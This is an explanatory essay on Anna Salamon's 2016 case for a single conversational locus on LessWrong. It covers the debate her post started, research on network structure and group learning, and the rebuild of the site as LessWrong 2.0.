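# Anna Salamon's case for a single conversational locus

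## What Salamon argued in 2016

A single conversational locus is one place whose main posts everyone in a community should have read, and where criticism reliably gets an answer. The term comes from Anna Salamon's post *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*, published on the community blog LessWrong on 27 November 2016. Salamon ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. She argued that people working on problems as hard as the risk from advanced artificial intelligence need such a place, and that LessWrong had stopped being one. The post received 365 comments and 176 points from readers' votes, more than twice the score of any other post on the site that month.

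Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, founded LessWrong in March 2009. Its first content was essays he had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Participants call these essays, which were arranged in thematic series to be read in order, the Sequences. For years, newcomers who raised basic objections could expect to be told to "read the Sequences". The community around the site overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. By 2016 most of LessWrong's leading writers had moved elsewhere. Scott Alexander, an early and regular contributor, had his own blog, Slate Star Codex, while Yudkowsky posted on Facebook and others used Tumblr or personal blogs. Members call this dispersal the rationalist diaspora. According to the EA Forum's history of the site, activity on LessWrong in 2015 was a fraction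 of its peak.

### The argument in order

Salamon opened by warning that the post gave her best bet, but that she used to think differently and could not set out an argument that would have changed her mind back then. She wrote that readers should stay somewhat suspicious until someone could, and asked them to help. The warning was fair, because she argued for some of her steps and only asserted others.

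Salamon's first claim, which she asserted outright, was that the world faces a deadly puzzle and needs "something like a miracle of good thought" to have decent odds of survival. One commenter considered everyday irrationality, political debate, climate change and war more urgent. But little of what follows depends on AI being the worst threat, because any group with a problem too hard for one person has to work out how to pool its thinking.

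Next came the claim that this small community had a real chance of helping, and here Salamon did offer evidence, in a footnote. AI risk had become fairly credible and mainstream by 2016. She credited this largely to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others who were active around 2008, with help from the communities that later grew up around them. With less confidence she added that the same people had probably found specific ways to make progress on AI and on other threats to human survival. They had also, she thought, hit on forecasting techniques similar to ones that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had shown to work. All this says more for the people than for a shared forum. The main item on the list is a success at getting others to take a problem seriously, which is some distance from solving it, and the circle she credited was at work before LessWrong existed. (It did have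 Overcoming Bias, which may have served the same purpose.)

Salamon argued that such a group must probably find a way to think cumulatively, so that later work builds on earlier work. The subjects she had in mind went well beyond technical AI safety to include the general state of the world, which might hold overlooked ways out, and the habits of thought and norms of conversation that make a group better at solving puzzles. In a second footnote, she gave two reasons to think a few people can add anything across so wide a field. The first was that smallish intellectual circles are generally the ones that put an analysis together, though she named no examples. Her other reason holds up better without examples. Even if somebody somewhere already knows each relevant fact, she argued, a small set of people still has to combine the facts and apply them to AI.

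Salamon argued that cumulative thinking calls for a conversation, a word she used in a narrow sense. In a conversation, people can reply to one another, rely on shared jargon and concepts, and build on arguments that the group has accepted as probably valid. When someone points out an apparent error, others take the point into account or answer it. The alternative is a lot of people having thoughts separately and sometimes inspiring one another. Salamon called a single conversation "pretty helpful", a weaker claim than the "must probably" of her previous step. This step needs evidence more than any of her others, but she gave none that groups with a single conversation do better.

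Salamon argued that this kind of conversation works better if there is a single "Schelling set" of posts. A Schelling point is the option people choose when they want to end up in the same place and expect others to choose it too. A Schelling set of posts is one that everyone reads because they expect everyone else to read it. In LessWrong's better years, each of five aspiring rationalists at a gathering could assume that the other four knew the main posts, but Salamon wrote that by late 2016 nobody could. Good writing still appeared, but there was no one place where enough upvotes meant that people would reliably read a post and respond, or where others would call out an author who later ignored its evidence. She was describing her own experience and gave no figures.

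Two weeks later Ben Hoffman, one of the bloggers who had planned to return to LessWrong, discussed the purpose of such a reading list in *Canons (What are they good for?)*. He used the word "canon" for the writing that members of a community can expect one another to have read, and noticed that people who wanted one had quite different benefits in mind. Some wanted common skills and norms, like those an engineer gets from professional training. Some wanted a shared set of results, so that nobody had to repeat earlier work. Others wanted everyone to discuss the same thing at the same time, as fans of a television series do after each episode.

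Accumulating results is the benefit closest to Salamon's argument, and Hoffman's comparison with academia counts against her on this point. Academics build on earlier work without all having read the same things. They cite their sources, and readers who do not know a source can look it up. Hoffman thought citation suited the purpose better than a compulsory canon because it shuts out fewer outsiders. In his view, rationalists and effective altruists lacked a stable, searchable archive. If he is right, cumulative thinking does not strictly require a common reading list.

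A reading list does more for skills and norms, but it takes a great deal of work. Yudkowsky spent a year writing the Sequences, and Hoffman doubted that anyone could push a canon on an existing community without a very large investment. A community can more easily form around a text, as LessWrong did around the Sequences. Having everybody discuss the same essay in the same week takes far less effort, and it prompts people to raise objections while they still matter. Hoffman did not expect that alone to produce deep original work.

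Salamon thought LessWrong was worth another try as the place for the conversation, and she considered two alternatives in a footnote. Arbital, a website that had just switched from explaining mathematics to hosting discussion, interested her because making debate work well was close to its central mission. She called the EA Forum, effective altruism's own discussion site, a plausible candidate, but wrote that people must be free to talk about a broad range of topics and that this felt easier on LessWrong, where they could also easily link to the Sequences. A commenter who used both sites said the range of topics was much wider on the EA Forum, where people could discuss any cause that interests effective altruists. The Sequences are the better reason for choosing LessWrong because they were the closest thing the community had to a canon, although people could link to them from any site.

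### A duty to post

Finally, Salamon suspected that most of the value of a common platform goes to the community at large and little of it to the person who writes there. People tend to supply too little of such benefits, which economists call externalities. As a remedy, she appealed to civic virtue, suggesting that anyone trying to make the world better could count reading, posting and commenting on the common site as part of that effort. She promised to do more of this herself, at least for a while, and said Hoffman, Sarah Constantin and Valentine Smith had similar plans.

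She added in parentheses that this holds at least if the effort can build up to an actual locus. This condition matters because someone who moves back to an empty site makes the effort but produces almost none of the benefit, which arrives only when most of the others are there too. In the thread under *On the importance of Less Wrong*, the commenter RyanCarey agreed that centralised discussion would be better and called the situation a tragedy of the commons, in which more people would post if they knew that others would. He proposed a conditional pledge in which bloggers would sign up to return, but nobody would have to move until the list passed a set number. Another commenter suggested 200 names.

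Such a pledge requires less virtue than Salamon asked for, since no one has to go first. She welcomed the idea but thought people could just start posting and build momentum. Another commenter was less hopeful about appeals to duty, warning that good writers tend to have little civic virtue because creative work is at odds with that motive.

### Elo's objection and the powers of p

The most exact statement of what a locus adds came out of a disagreement further down the thread. Elo, a user who had put a lot of work into fixing the site, denied that the community needed a single Schelling point and offered the essay "Crony Beliefs" as evidence. The essay had appeared on a separate blog, Melting Asphalt, and LessWrong had only a link to it, which a user posted on 3 November. Yet people across the diaspora were referring to it. Elo argued that valuable articles spread through a "mesh network",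 and that anyone active in the diaspora would still remember this one a year later, even if it was hard to find on LessWrong.

The person who replied, very likely Salamon since Elo had addressed her by name, agreed that ideas mostly do spread but said the network had no process for creating common knowledge that an idea had spread. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The reply added that a critic with a clear and correct objection couldn't trust others to press the original author until an answer came.

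Salamon framed the point in terms of p, the chance that a given person has read a given post. For a writer to rely on that post, the reader must have read it and the writer must know that, which she put at about p². This must also be true of enough of the audience that the writer can skip the laborious explanation for everyone else, which makes it perhaps p³. Each further post the writer relies on lowers the probability again. She concluded that "p^4 or something" had to be large, and wished she knew how to model it more coherently.

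Salamon's exponents are loose, because the chance that you have read something and that I know you have need not be exactly p². To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose five people meet, and each has read a given post with probability p, independently of the others. All five have read it with probability p⁵, which is 0.59 if p is 0.9 and 0.08 if p is 0.6. If the discussion draws on three posts, the exponent rises to 15 and the probabilities fall to 0.21 and 0.0005. A fall in readership from 90% to 60%, which might not alarm an author, therefore makes it about 440 times less likely that all five people have read all three posts.

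Independence is a doubtful assumption, because people who read one rationalist blog tend to read others. At the opposite extreme, the same 60% of people would read everything and the rest nothing. Anyone who had read one of the three posts would then have read all three, and the three-post figure would return to 0.08.

| Chance that all five people have read | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| one given post | 0.59 | 0.08 |
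| three posts, if each person reads each post independently | 0.21 | 0.0005 |
| three posts, if the same people read everything | 0.59 | 0.08 |

A shared venue can therefore help both by raising p and by aligning what people read. At p = 0.6, alignment alone multiplies the three-post figure by about 165. A single blog that everyone follows produces the same overlap, and Hoffman observed that Slate Star Codex had to some degree taken over LessWrong's role as a hub. But such a blog doesn't help a critic who wants an answer from someone on another blog.

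Requiring all five people to have read all three posts is also a harsh test. A blogger with a thousand readers doesn't need every one of them to have done so. At p = 0.6, with independent reading, about 22% of them will have read all three posts, against 60% if the same people read everything. That gap is still wide, but it is much smaller than a factor of 165 and probably closer to what most writers face.

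Common knowledge depends on what people know about one another's reading, which none of these figures measures. To have it, a community needs a visible signal of what everyone should have seen. One comment proposed norms under which people would post any argument they wanted the community to know about to LessWrong or another central place, and everyone would keep up with the posts that got the most votes or that the site promoted. LessWrong was poorly set up for this. One regular found Salamon's post only through a Facebook link, because it had gone to the promoted section, which he no longer checked. Another user found that on Feedly, a feed reader, the feed for promoted posts had about 11,000 followers, while the feed for the discussion section, where the regulars were, had 96.

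Personal feeds make the problem worse. One commenter said that a LessWrong showing only 25 favourite writers would be exciting, whereas the existing site was boring. The reply was that when each person sees a different selection, as on Facebook, nobody can treat any particular argument as common ground.

A sceptic followed up by saying that a writer need only name a concept and link to it. Another participant gave "motte and bailey" as an example of where linking can fail. The phrase means defending a modest claim under challenge and then going back to a bolder one. Its standard explanation was a Slate Star Codex essay tied up with politics, so linking to it could derail a discussion of something else. A third commenter distrusted shared vocabulary because people can say "motte and bailey" and walk away from an argument that deserved more work. Someone else replied that having a name for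 an idea had helped effective altruists correct it more quickly. They had adopted "replaceability", the idea that someone else will do a job if you turn it down, as a guide to choosing careers, and later said they had put too much weight on it.

The mesh network also works best for people who are already in it. One participant described a friend who had written a book that might interest rationalists and wanted to know how to reach them. Few people would read a post on LessWrong, so the friend had to rely on an insider to spread the word. Elo's example does not address this problem, because "Crony Beliefs" is something that did spread through the network.

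### A small core for everyone

Even on a site that everyone visits, p falls as the number of posts grows. A commenter who half agreed with Salamon raised this problem, arguing that a large community is valuable partly because it can explore many areas in moderate depth, such as good habits of reasoning, personal productivity and technical AI safety. Each area can lead to detailed conversations. Nobody can follow them all, and putting them in one place makes it harder for people to find the ones they want to follow. The commenter wanted a separate locus for each topic and a good way to get up to speed on any of them.

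A comment under *On the importance of Less Wrong*, probably also by Salamon, proposed having both. Everyone would keep up with a central core. There would also be topical centres, whose contributors would follow the core and their own subject but could ignore the other centres. The core probably belonged on LessWrong or somewhere similar. However large the community became, the core could have few enough posts for one person to keep up with if the standard for getting in rose.

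In the example's terms, this keeps p high for the few posts that everyone relies on and lets it fall for the rest. This asks for less than the post's title suggests, and is closer to a short common reading list with several conversations around it than to one conversation. Someone also has to choose what goes on the list. The commenter accepted the division and thought the community was already large enough to need it, but doubted that LessWrong's format suited the core, because it was very unclear how much reading would count as keeping up. They preferred a curated selection with fairly clear boundaries, and wanted the topical centres on the same site so that people could find them.

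## Whether a group thinks better in one place

Some people who replied to Salamon in 2016 thought a common site could make a community think worse, by closing it to outsiders or by leading its members to agree too soon. Researchers have used computer models and experiments with volunteers to study the danger of early agreement, and their results conflict.

### Reading mostly one another

A commenter on Salamon's post had "serious doubts" that rationalists were so much wiser than everyone else that they should read one another at the expense of outsiders. Groups favour their own members, and the commenter wanted strong evidence before attributing the wish for a common site to anything other than this favouritism.

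One commenter noted that economists mostly cite other economists, and granted that in-group bias probably explains some of that, but said it "hasn't fatally wounded economics". Another offered the Austrian School, a dissenting tradition in economics, as a case where the criticism holds. The comparison with economics is a little generous to LessWrong. Economics has thousands of researchers at rival institutions, and when a mistake suits one group, someone in another usually has a reason to attack it. Bloggers who share a founder and a set of founding essays have fewer such rivals, and gathering on one site doesn't add any.

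A participant who had worked on the 2016 LessWrong survey thought the community had basically ignored Philip Tetlock's latest research on forecasting. The participant suspected that most users had never heard of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's large forecasting study, but the survey hadn't asked about it. If the suspicion was right, it is awkward for Salamon, who had counted the community's similarity to Tetlock's methods as part of its record, though people can find good techniques while paying little attention to the outsider who tested them.

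An exchange about free will in the same thread showed how this can happen. One participant said that determinism and real choice don't conflict, because people and their choices are both parts of a universe that follows physical laws. A critic replied that philosophers had long known that the answer depends on how free will is defined, and that the participant hadn't defined it. The critic added that some academic theories base free will on randomness in physics, without appealing to magic. The first participant was more interested in where the feeling of free will comes from than in the traditional debate, and the discussion stopped there. Members who treat such a question as settled can move on to harder ones, but if the critic was right, they have all skipped the same objection.

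Another complaint concerned LessWrong in its better years. One commenter said that people who raised an objection and were told to "read the Sequences" too often found the same objection already in the comments there, unanswered. If that happened often, LessWrong fell short of being a locus even then. A defender of the phrase said it saved a lot of trouble, since most objections to the basics were unoriginal and uninformed, though a few were interesting. The critic wanted the community to treat the Sequences as version 0.0 and revise them, partly because "cults don't revise doctrine". Revision would keep the common starting point and let objectors change it, but it would take a great deal of work.

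One supporter of a common site argued that most people want to belong to something, so a group that values reason needs some civic pride to hold its members to a higher standard. Another supporter agreed that rationalists should be a tribe. A sceptic replied that rationalists may already belong to other tribes and that tribalism strengthens groupthink.

### One set of editors

A commenter working on Map and Territory, a new rationalist group blog, thought a single source was weak, partly because no movement that reaches much of the population has only one. A movement may start from one source, but as it succeeds it spreads through thousands of voices in many places and loses its centre. A single venue also leaves readers who dislike its editors' choices with nowhere else to go, unless it shares out editorial power as Reddit does. The commenter suspected that much of the wish to revive LessWrong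 was nostalgia, and admitted playing on that nostalgia when announcing Map and Territory.

This argument is about spreading ideas, which the commenter said seemed to be what mattered, but Salamon wanted people to solve a problem together. A movement can win followers through thousands of people who contradict one another, but someone building on an argument has to know which version of it the others accept.

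One person in the thread conceded that complete centralisation was obviously wrong, but said complete dispersal made it harder to find good writing, bring in newcomers and make progress. They argued that without any centre, the community wasn't building up a common set of methods, which can make conversations much faster. Their example was "tabooing" a word, a LessWrong technique in which people stop using a disputed term and say what they mean by it. Someone else asked what was so bad about a divided discussion, since it exposes ideas to more people.

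In July 2019 a LessWrong writer argued that when people leave a common place, one split tends to lead to more. Martin Luther did not want to start his own church, yet North America alone now has more than 40 Lutheran denominations. On internet forums, people who dislike the moderators set up a near-copy with new moderators, who then drive out others. The writer thought the dispersal from LessWrong had done the same kind of harm, and that "go make your own space" works as a dismissal only because most people don't do it.

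Readers objected that churches demand exclusive loyalty, whereas anybody can follow several blogs. One added that if people left, the old centre had probably been unable to coordinate them anyway. The writer answered that reforming a shared place is often harder than leaving it, but benefits everyone there. The writer also did not object to groups that separate in order to specialise and remain allies. That exception covers much of the rationalist diaspora, since Scott Alexander's blog differed from LessWrong in more than its moderators. Another reader observed that in about ten years no whole cause had left effective altruism, although people in several had considered it. The historical examples show that splits can multiply, but they don't establish how often this happens.

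### Small circles and shorthand

One commenter agreed with Salamon about the value of small intellectual circles, but wondered whether the best size was much smaller than LessWrong. In their experience, the site had spread ideas well, but most new thinking came from smaller groups who met in person. The commenter suggested that a few people chosen for their ability and will to work on the problem might do better in their own online space.

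Another participant, who had watched what happens to the people outside such a space, said that a community's most accomplished members tend to withdraw to a "VIP island". The rest then have nobody to look up to, and the community eventually dies. This participant argued that a group of hundreds or thousands has benefits that nobody gets by giving all their attention to their ten best friends. The two comments are compatible if small groups come up with ideas and a larger site tests them and brings in new people. But that requires the small groups to publish, and they have little reason to if they already have the readers they want.

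Shared vocabulary raises a similar problem. The commenter who distrusted the phrase "motte and bailey" gave the example of a believer who says under challenge that God is just the order and love in the universe, but who also believes in a powerful being who punishes enemies. The believer may be looking for common ground, and with some work the two sides might find a defensible claim between the modest one and the bold one. The commenter compared such phrases to mathematical symbols, which let people use a complicated idea without thinking it through each time. The commenter admitted that for a community, the time saved might be worth more than the thinking lost, though that depends on how often the group is right about what it has stopped discussing.

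One sceptic thought it was too early for "a useful singular discussion" because each world view needed its own space first. The sceptic planned to test ideas against the world and come back if they held up.

### Why seeing less can help

Philosophers and social scientists have modelled something close to the sceptic's plan. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Simulated agents repeatedly choose between two options, such as an old medical treatment whose success rate they know and a new one that may be better or worse. Each agent starts with an opinion of the new treatment, uses whichever treatment looks better, and sees its own results and those of the agents it is linked to. It then adjusts its opinion by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability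 given new evidence.

An example with invented numbers shows how good communication can mislead such a group. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 60%, but five doctors know only that the new one cures either 60% or 40%. Ada thinks the new treatment is 70% likely to be better, Ben thinks 60%, and Cleo, Dan and Eva think 40%. Only Ada and Ben try it, on ten patients each. Ada is unlucky and cures three, when the chance of curing three or fewer is about 5%. Ben cures five, which is no evidence either way.

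If all five doctors see all the results, Ada's confidence falls to 32% and Ben's to 23%, and both return to the old treatment. Nobody is then using the new one, so the doctors get no more evidence about it, and all five stay with the worse treatment permanently.

Suppose the doctors instead sit in a circle in the order Ada, Cleo, Ben, Dan, Eva, and each sees only the two neighbours' results. Ada still gives up. Ben hasn't seen her results, so he stays at 60% and treats ten more patients. He cures seven, and his confidence rises to 88%. Dan, who sits next to him, goes from 40% to 77% and starts using the new treatment too, which gives Eva some evidence. Ben could also have been unlucky, but a single bad run no longer decides the outcome for the whole group.

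In Zollman's simulations, groups arranged in a circle settled on the better option more often, but more slowly, than groups in which everyone saw everything. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he applied the idea to stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Zollman suggested that some researchers might have kept looking if fewer had heard of the 1954 study.

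The 2010 paper also has a result that supports Salamon's case. When agents start with extreme opinions that take a lot of evidence to shift, full communication does better, because their stubbornness already keeps both options under consideration. Stubborn agents who also see little of one another's work do badly, since they may go on disagreeing for too long. Whether rationalists should worry about agreeing too early therefore depends partly on how stubborn they are, and a community of people with their own blogs probably has plenty of firm opinions.

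David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) found a similar trade-off between speed and quality in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Their 100 agents searched for good solutions to a problem whose parts interact, so a series of small improvements can lead to a decent solution that is far from the best. Agents copied a neighbour who was doing better or, if there was none, tried a small change of their own. Well-connected groups improved quickly but then stopped improving, because everybody had copied the same decent solution. Poorly connected groups improved more slowly but did better in the long run.

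### How far the models reach

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) tests Zollman's model under different settings. Seeing less helps only in a small range of cases where learning is hard, because the group is small, each agent gathers little evidence or the two options are nearly equal. In other cases, nearly every group finds the better option, and a well-connected group finds it sooner. In the example of the doctors, one who gives the better treatment to ten patients has a 17% chance of curing fewer than half of them. With 100 patients the chance is under 2%, so the doctors have far fewer misleading results to pass on.

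The narrow range helps Salamon's case less than it seems to, because the problem she had in mind plausibly falls inside it. Her community was small and there was little evidence about advanced AI in 2016, so it would probably be among the groups most at risk of dropping a good idea after everyone had read the same discouraging result.

But the models leave out most of what she wanted from a shared place. They vary who sees whose results. Zollman's agents agree from the start on what the options are and what each result means, and none of them makes a mistake that another could point out. Even the scattered doctors in the circle never misunderstand one another, so they already have the common premises that Salamon thought rationalists had lost by scattering. No one can tell Ada that ten patients are too few to justify giving up, because her calculation is already correct. In a real discussion,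 a critic might notice that a famous negative study had used a poor method, and with a good forum everyone who had relied on the study would hear about it.

### Experiments with people

People do not always copy one another as readily as Lazer and Friedman's agents. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a hidden map for oil over 15 rounds. Players in a network could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. Networks that spread news to the whole group in fewer steps did better, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map with features thought to favour slower ones. They traced the difference to how players chose between copying and exploring, a choice the network itself affected.

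This result counts against applying the models directly to people, but it is weaker evidence for a common forum, because every player in every network saw the same number of others. Mason and Watts varied only how the players were linked and had no condition in which all 16 saw the same information. Players also learned at once how good each location was, which nobody can do with an argument about the future of AI.

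Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016) used a task closer to what Salamon meant by cumulative thinking, in which players made new products by building on earlier ones. Partly connected groups produced more varied and more complex results than fully connected ones. Players in fully connected groups tended to learn from the most successful member and follow the same path, while partly connected groups kept different paths going and could later combine them. Of these experiments, this one challenges the case for a single conversation most directly, though its players shared products and did not argue about them.

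In *Facts and Figuring* (2015), Jesse Shore, Ethan Bernstein and David Lazer gave networks of 16 people a mystery to solve from scattered clues. In clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with one another, people gathered more varied information but came up with fewer different theories. A group of friends who all read each other's blogs is clustered, so splitting a community into such groups may not produce the variety of ideas that the models predict.

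Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of points. Some people saw their partners' answers after every round, some saw them occasionally and some never did. Constant contact improved the average answer but made people explore less, so they found the best route less often than people working alone. Groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as people working alone, and their average answer was close to that of groups in constant contact.

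That pattern better suits a forum where people bring work they have done elsewhere than one where they talk all day. Building a canon may also reduce exploration. When people in the 2018 study could save and reload their best earlier answer, their average improved but they explored less, much as they did when they could always see their partners' answers.

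## How the post fed into LessWrong 2.0

Sixteen months after Salamon's post, LessWrong had new software, a dedicated team and someone with the authority to run the site. Her post helped bring this about, but other people had been trying to revive the site for at least a year before she wrote it, and Oliver Habryka, who built most of the new version, had his own reasons for doing so. The post's possible influence depends partly on what had gone wrong with the site, and most of the evidence on that is participants' recollections.

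### Why the writers left

Scott Alexander gave the fullest account of LessWrong's decline, in an eight-point Reddit comment that Habryka quoted in 2017. He thought Yudkowsky could write about decision theory, metaphysics and self-help as parts of one philosophy without sounding dull or like a crank. Nobody else managed this, so readers who came for one subject found a bulletin board full of the others. He also thought that topics such as AI and the failings of academia attracted real cranks. The members ranged from engineers with physics doctorates to lonely fourteen-year-olds, and people grew embarrassed to be seen there. The rule against politics was vague and poorly enforced. The site had a Main section for careful work and a Discussion section for everything else, and most writers lost the confidence to post in Main. LessWrong eventually got a reputation as a place where only clueless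 newcomers posted, which kept everyone else away.

Alexander worried that every attempt at revival had tried to break that last vicious circle and ignored what had started it. His warning applies to Salamon's post, since it tried to break the circle by asking good writers to come back.

In the comments on the post, Sarah Constantin gave a simpler explanation, which was that the best writers had found other work. Yudkowsky left to do research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Salamon left to run the Center for Applied Rationality, and Constantin joined MetaMed, a medical research company that launched in 2013. One commenter objected that departures should leave room for new people. Another replied that they had for a while, and that two rising writers, lukeprog and So8res, had produced a lot of fascinating work until MIRI recruited them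 both. If so, the community's success in founding organisations was also taking writers away from its forum.

Viliam, a former moderator, put more weight on a single user who used a stream of fake accounts to vote down people he disagreed with. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, discussion of the harassment began in June 2014, LessWrong banned the user in July, and he had apparently returned under another name by December. Viliam said moderators could delete comments and ban accounts, but couldn't cancel the votes those accounts had cast or find fake accounts that voted without commenting. He said a new account took about ten seconds to create. One commenter thought this was probably enough to explain the decline. The dates suggest otherwise, because Yudkowsky had turned mainly to fiction and Alexander had started his own blog around 2013, though the harassment better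 explains why people didn't come back.

Nobody stopped him partly because nobody was clearly in charge. A user called Alexandros complained that he couldn't tell who owned, moderated or was working on LessWrong. Someone who had coordinated work on the site wrote that the people who felt entitled to design changes were not the ones who felt entitled to spend money. The code, an old copy of Reddit's, also discouraged volunteers. One programmer tried to add a page where moderators could see who had voted on a comment, which was what Viliam had needed. The programmer gave up after four to six hours of reading the code, expecting to need another ten to fifteen.

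Habryka agreed with Alexandros. He argued that any online platform decays unless someone has the motivation, authority and resources to keep repairing it, so the real question was why LessWrong should have succeeded. His argument accounts well for faults that lasted for years, but less well for why Yudkowsky and Alexander left when they did.

The best figures come from a 2016 survey of the diaspora, run before Salamon wrote. The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* reports that 84.6% of respondents had not commented on LessWrong that year. 832 people said they were active on Slate Star Codex, 353 on LessWrong and 350 on the rationalist part of Tumblr.

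| Would you consider rejoining LessWrong? | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| I never left | 40.6% |
| Yes | 33.8% |
| Yes, under certain conditions | 12.5% |
| No | 13.1% |

The survey's author summed up the conditions people had set as "Content, content, content." Better software would not be enough, because people wanted a reason to visit. Although 668 people said they had never left, that is nearly twice the number who were active on the site, and the author suspected that many had taken the question to be about the community. About two-thirds of respondents had never posted anything on LessWrong, so the survey is mostly evidence about readers. They would have welcomed a livelier site, but other people would have had to write for it. They also didn't share Salamon's main concern, since 31% wanted a successor to focus less on AI and only 13% wanted it to focus more.

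### The first month

Some writers returned at once. Salamon soon listed seven new posts by Constantin, Ben Hoffman and Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety. Constantin and others had already been recruiting bloggers, and Salamon suspected that their efforts had partly caused both these posts and her own.

Ryan Carey thought the recruiters faced a hard task. He argued that a post on LessWrong looked worse than one on Medium, a popular blogging platform, and that fewer people would share it. The comments would be ruder, and academics and policy people would think less of it. The one attraction he saw was the chance to take part in a community with unusually well-informed opinions. Salamon replied that the design was probably worth fixing, but that most posts didn't need to spread widely and might benefit from the "relative quiet of a stable community" whose members understood the background.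 That quiet may help the community's thinking, but the writer still gives up a larger audience.

Other people raised further drawbacks of posting to LessWrong. If a blogger copied posts there, search engines might treat the original as a duplicate and rank LessWrong's version above it. Vipul Naik pointed out that votes let everyone see when a post is poorly received. He remembered a writer who was disheartened by the response on LessWrong, even though it was better than the writer would have received on a personal blog.

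Carey's conditional pledge addressed the fear of moving to an empty site, but two hundred people who kept it would still have found the site ugly and the comments rude. He knew this, and suggested using the move to improve manners on the site, or raising money for developers. Another commenter said people had talked about such a pledge before and nothing had come of it.

In January 2017 a participant reviewed the effort in *Thoughts on "Operation Make Less Wrong the single conversational locus", Month 1*. The participant wrote that old-timers had been very active for a week or two, and that decent posts had kept coming since, but they were less inspiring and the comments were not good enough to motivate anyone. The participant didn't know whether to try harder or change tactics. This is one person's impression, without counts, but it is what Alexander and Carey would have predicted from an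 appeal to duty that left the site unchanged.

In the comments, a user called Vaniver suggested that the effort might have lost momentum when the site's best answer to vote abuse was to disable downvotes for everyone. Gordon Worley said he didn't feel able to share LessWrong articles with most people he knew, because the site was respectable only to its own members.

### Someone to say yes

In the comments under Salamon's post, Alexandros argued that no revival would work without clear ownership. He wanted a "benevolent dictator for life", programmers' joking term for the person with the final say on a project. Salamon nominated Vaniver (Matthew Graves) and proposed that he set the site's norms, decide on changes and raise money. He already had administrator's powers, but she suspected that he deferred too often to people who spent little time on the site. Several users seconded the nomination.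 One worried that people were choosing him only because he was well known, and Vaniver held off accepting so that others could suggest alternatives.

The joke overstated his position, since MIRI owned the site and the company Trike Apps maintained it for free. A commenter, probably Salamon, offered to talk to both.

In January Vaniver announced that a new organisation would have LessWrong as its main project. He wrote that the old code was so bad it would be easier to start with a new codebase. His "optimistic estimate" was that they would be ready to move the database in about two weeks, but the public first saw the new site eight months later.

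Some of that delay came from waiting for Arbital. One of its developers had written under Salamon's post that a public beta should be ready in two weeks. Carey thought it might be best to see whether Arbital worked before doing anything else. Alexandros thought the offer was harmful, because a vague promise of something better gives everyone a reason to put off fixing what they have. That happened with Habryka, who mattered most to the project. He wrote in September 2017 that he had put off working on LessWrong for a few months in the hope that Arbital would solve the site's problems, although Arbital had never really promised to. Arbital's plan then failed, and he considered the months wasted. By his account, he had been the main person on the project for only the last four months.

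### Habryka's plan

Habryka published his plan in mid-September 2017. He quoted six steps of Salamon's argument in full, from the deadly puzzle to the loss of a single conversation, and saw the purpose of a locus as creating common knowledge that people can build on. He wrote that he could read an excellent discussion on Facebook and have forgotten it a week later, and that such a discussion had no title and was hard to link to. He compared the community to a physics profession with no journals, no textbook publishers and a single ten-year-old textbook.

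He saw three bottlenecks, the biggest of which was building on earlier work. To ease it, he put a core canon on the front page: the Sequences in book form, a selection of Alexander's essays, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. He expected the canon to change, and wanted a good enough argument against part of it to be able to replace that part. This partly meets a critic's 2016 request for revisable Sequences. Any user could also gather posts into a new sequence for others to vote on.

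The site would record how much of each sequence a user had read and offer a badge to anyone who finished one. The badge would let a writer see that someone else had read a text, which addresses a part of Salamon's p that more reading alone can't improve. But it was optional and covered collections rather than recent posts.

Habryka next considered how to separate good posts from the rest, with Alexander's criticisms in mind. He wanted to keep naive essays on the site but stop forcing everybody to read them. He argued that newcomers to any subject have bad ideas and learn by hearing what is wrong with them, and long-standing commenters had told him that they took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often. A new post would appear only on its author's page and to the author's subscribers until a moderator or a user with high karma promoted it to the front page. Moderators would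 also pick about three posts a week that seemed most important for everyone to know, and send them out by email and RSS feed. This selection resembled the small central core that someone had proposed in Salamon's thread.

Votes would no longer count equally. A vote's weight would be the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so each extra point of weight would require five times as much karma. A user with 25 karma would have a weight of 2, one with 625 a weight of 4, and one with 3,125 a weight of 5. Experienced users would have more say, but a group of less experienced users could still outvote them. Three users with 25 karma each, for example, would have a combined weight of 6, enough to outvote one user with 3,125. Taken literally, the formula gives an account with one point of karma no weight at all. That would have weakened an attack by new fake accounts, though the site would need to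 set a minimum weight for newcomers' votes to count.

Moderation was the last bottleneck, and the planned features addressed Viliam's complaints almost one by one. Moderators would be able to cancel a user's past and future votes, see who had upvoted a post and check an account's IP address. A larger group of volunteers, the "Sunshine Regiment", could temporarily suspend a comment thread or step in when a discussion went wrong.

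Readers saw gaps in the plan. One thought that LessWrong had declined because it lost insightful, unusual people who were happy to argue for fun, and that nothing in the plan would bring them back. Another asked whether Habryka had interviewed anyone outside the community, such as psychologists or national security people, and feared he was building a site for existing rationalists. Habryka answered that online communities fail more often by being boring than by being weird. The planned features also couldn't supply good posts, which were the survey respondents' main demand and Alexander's first worry.

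### Money and a vote

The project had $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who had helped Habryka with the site's architecture. The money would pay for salaries and upkeep. The project legally belonged to the Center for Applied Rationality, Salamon's organisation.

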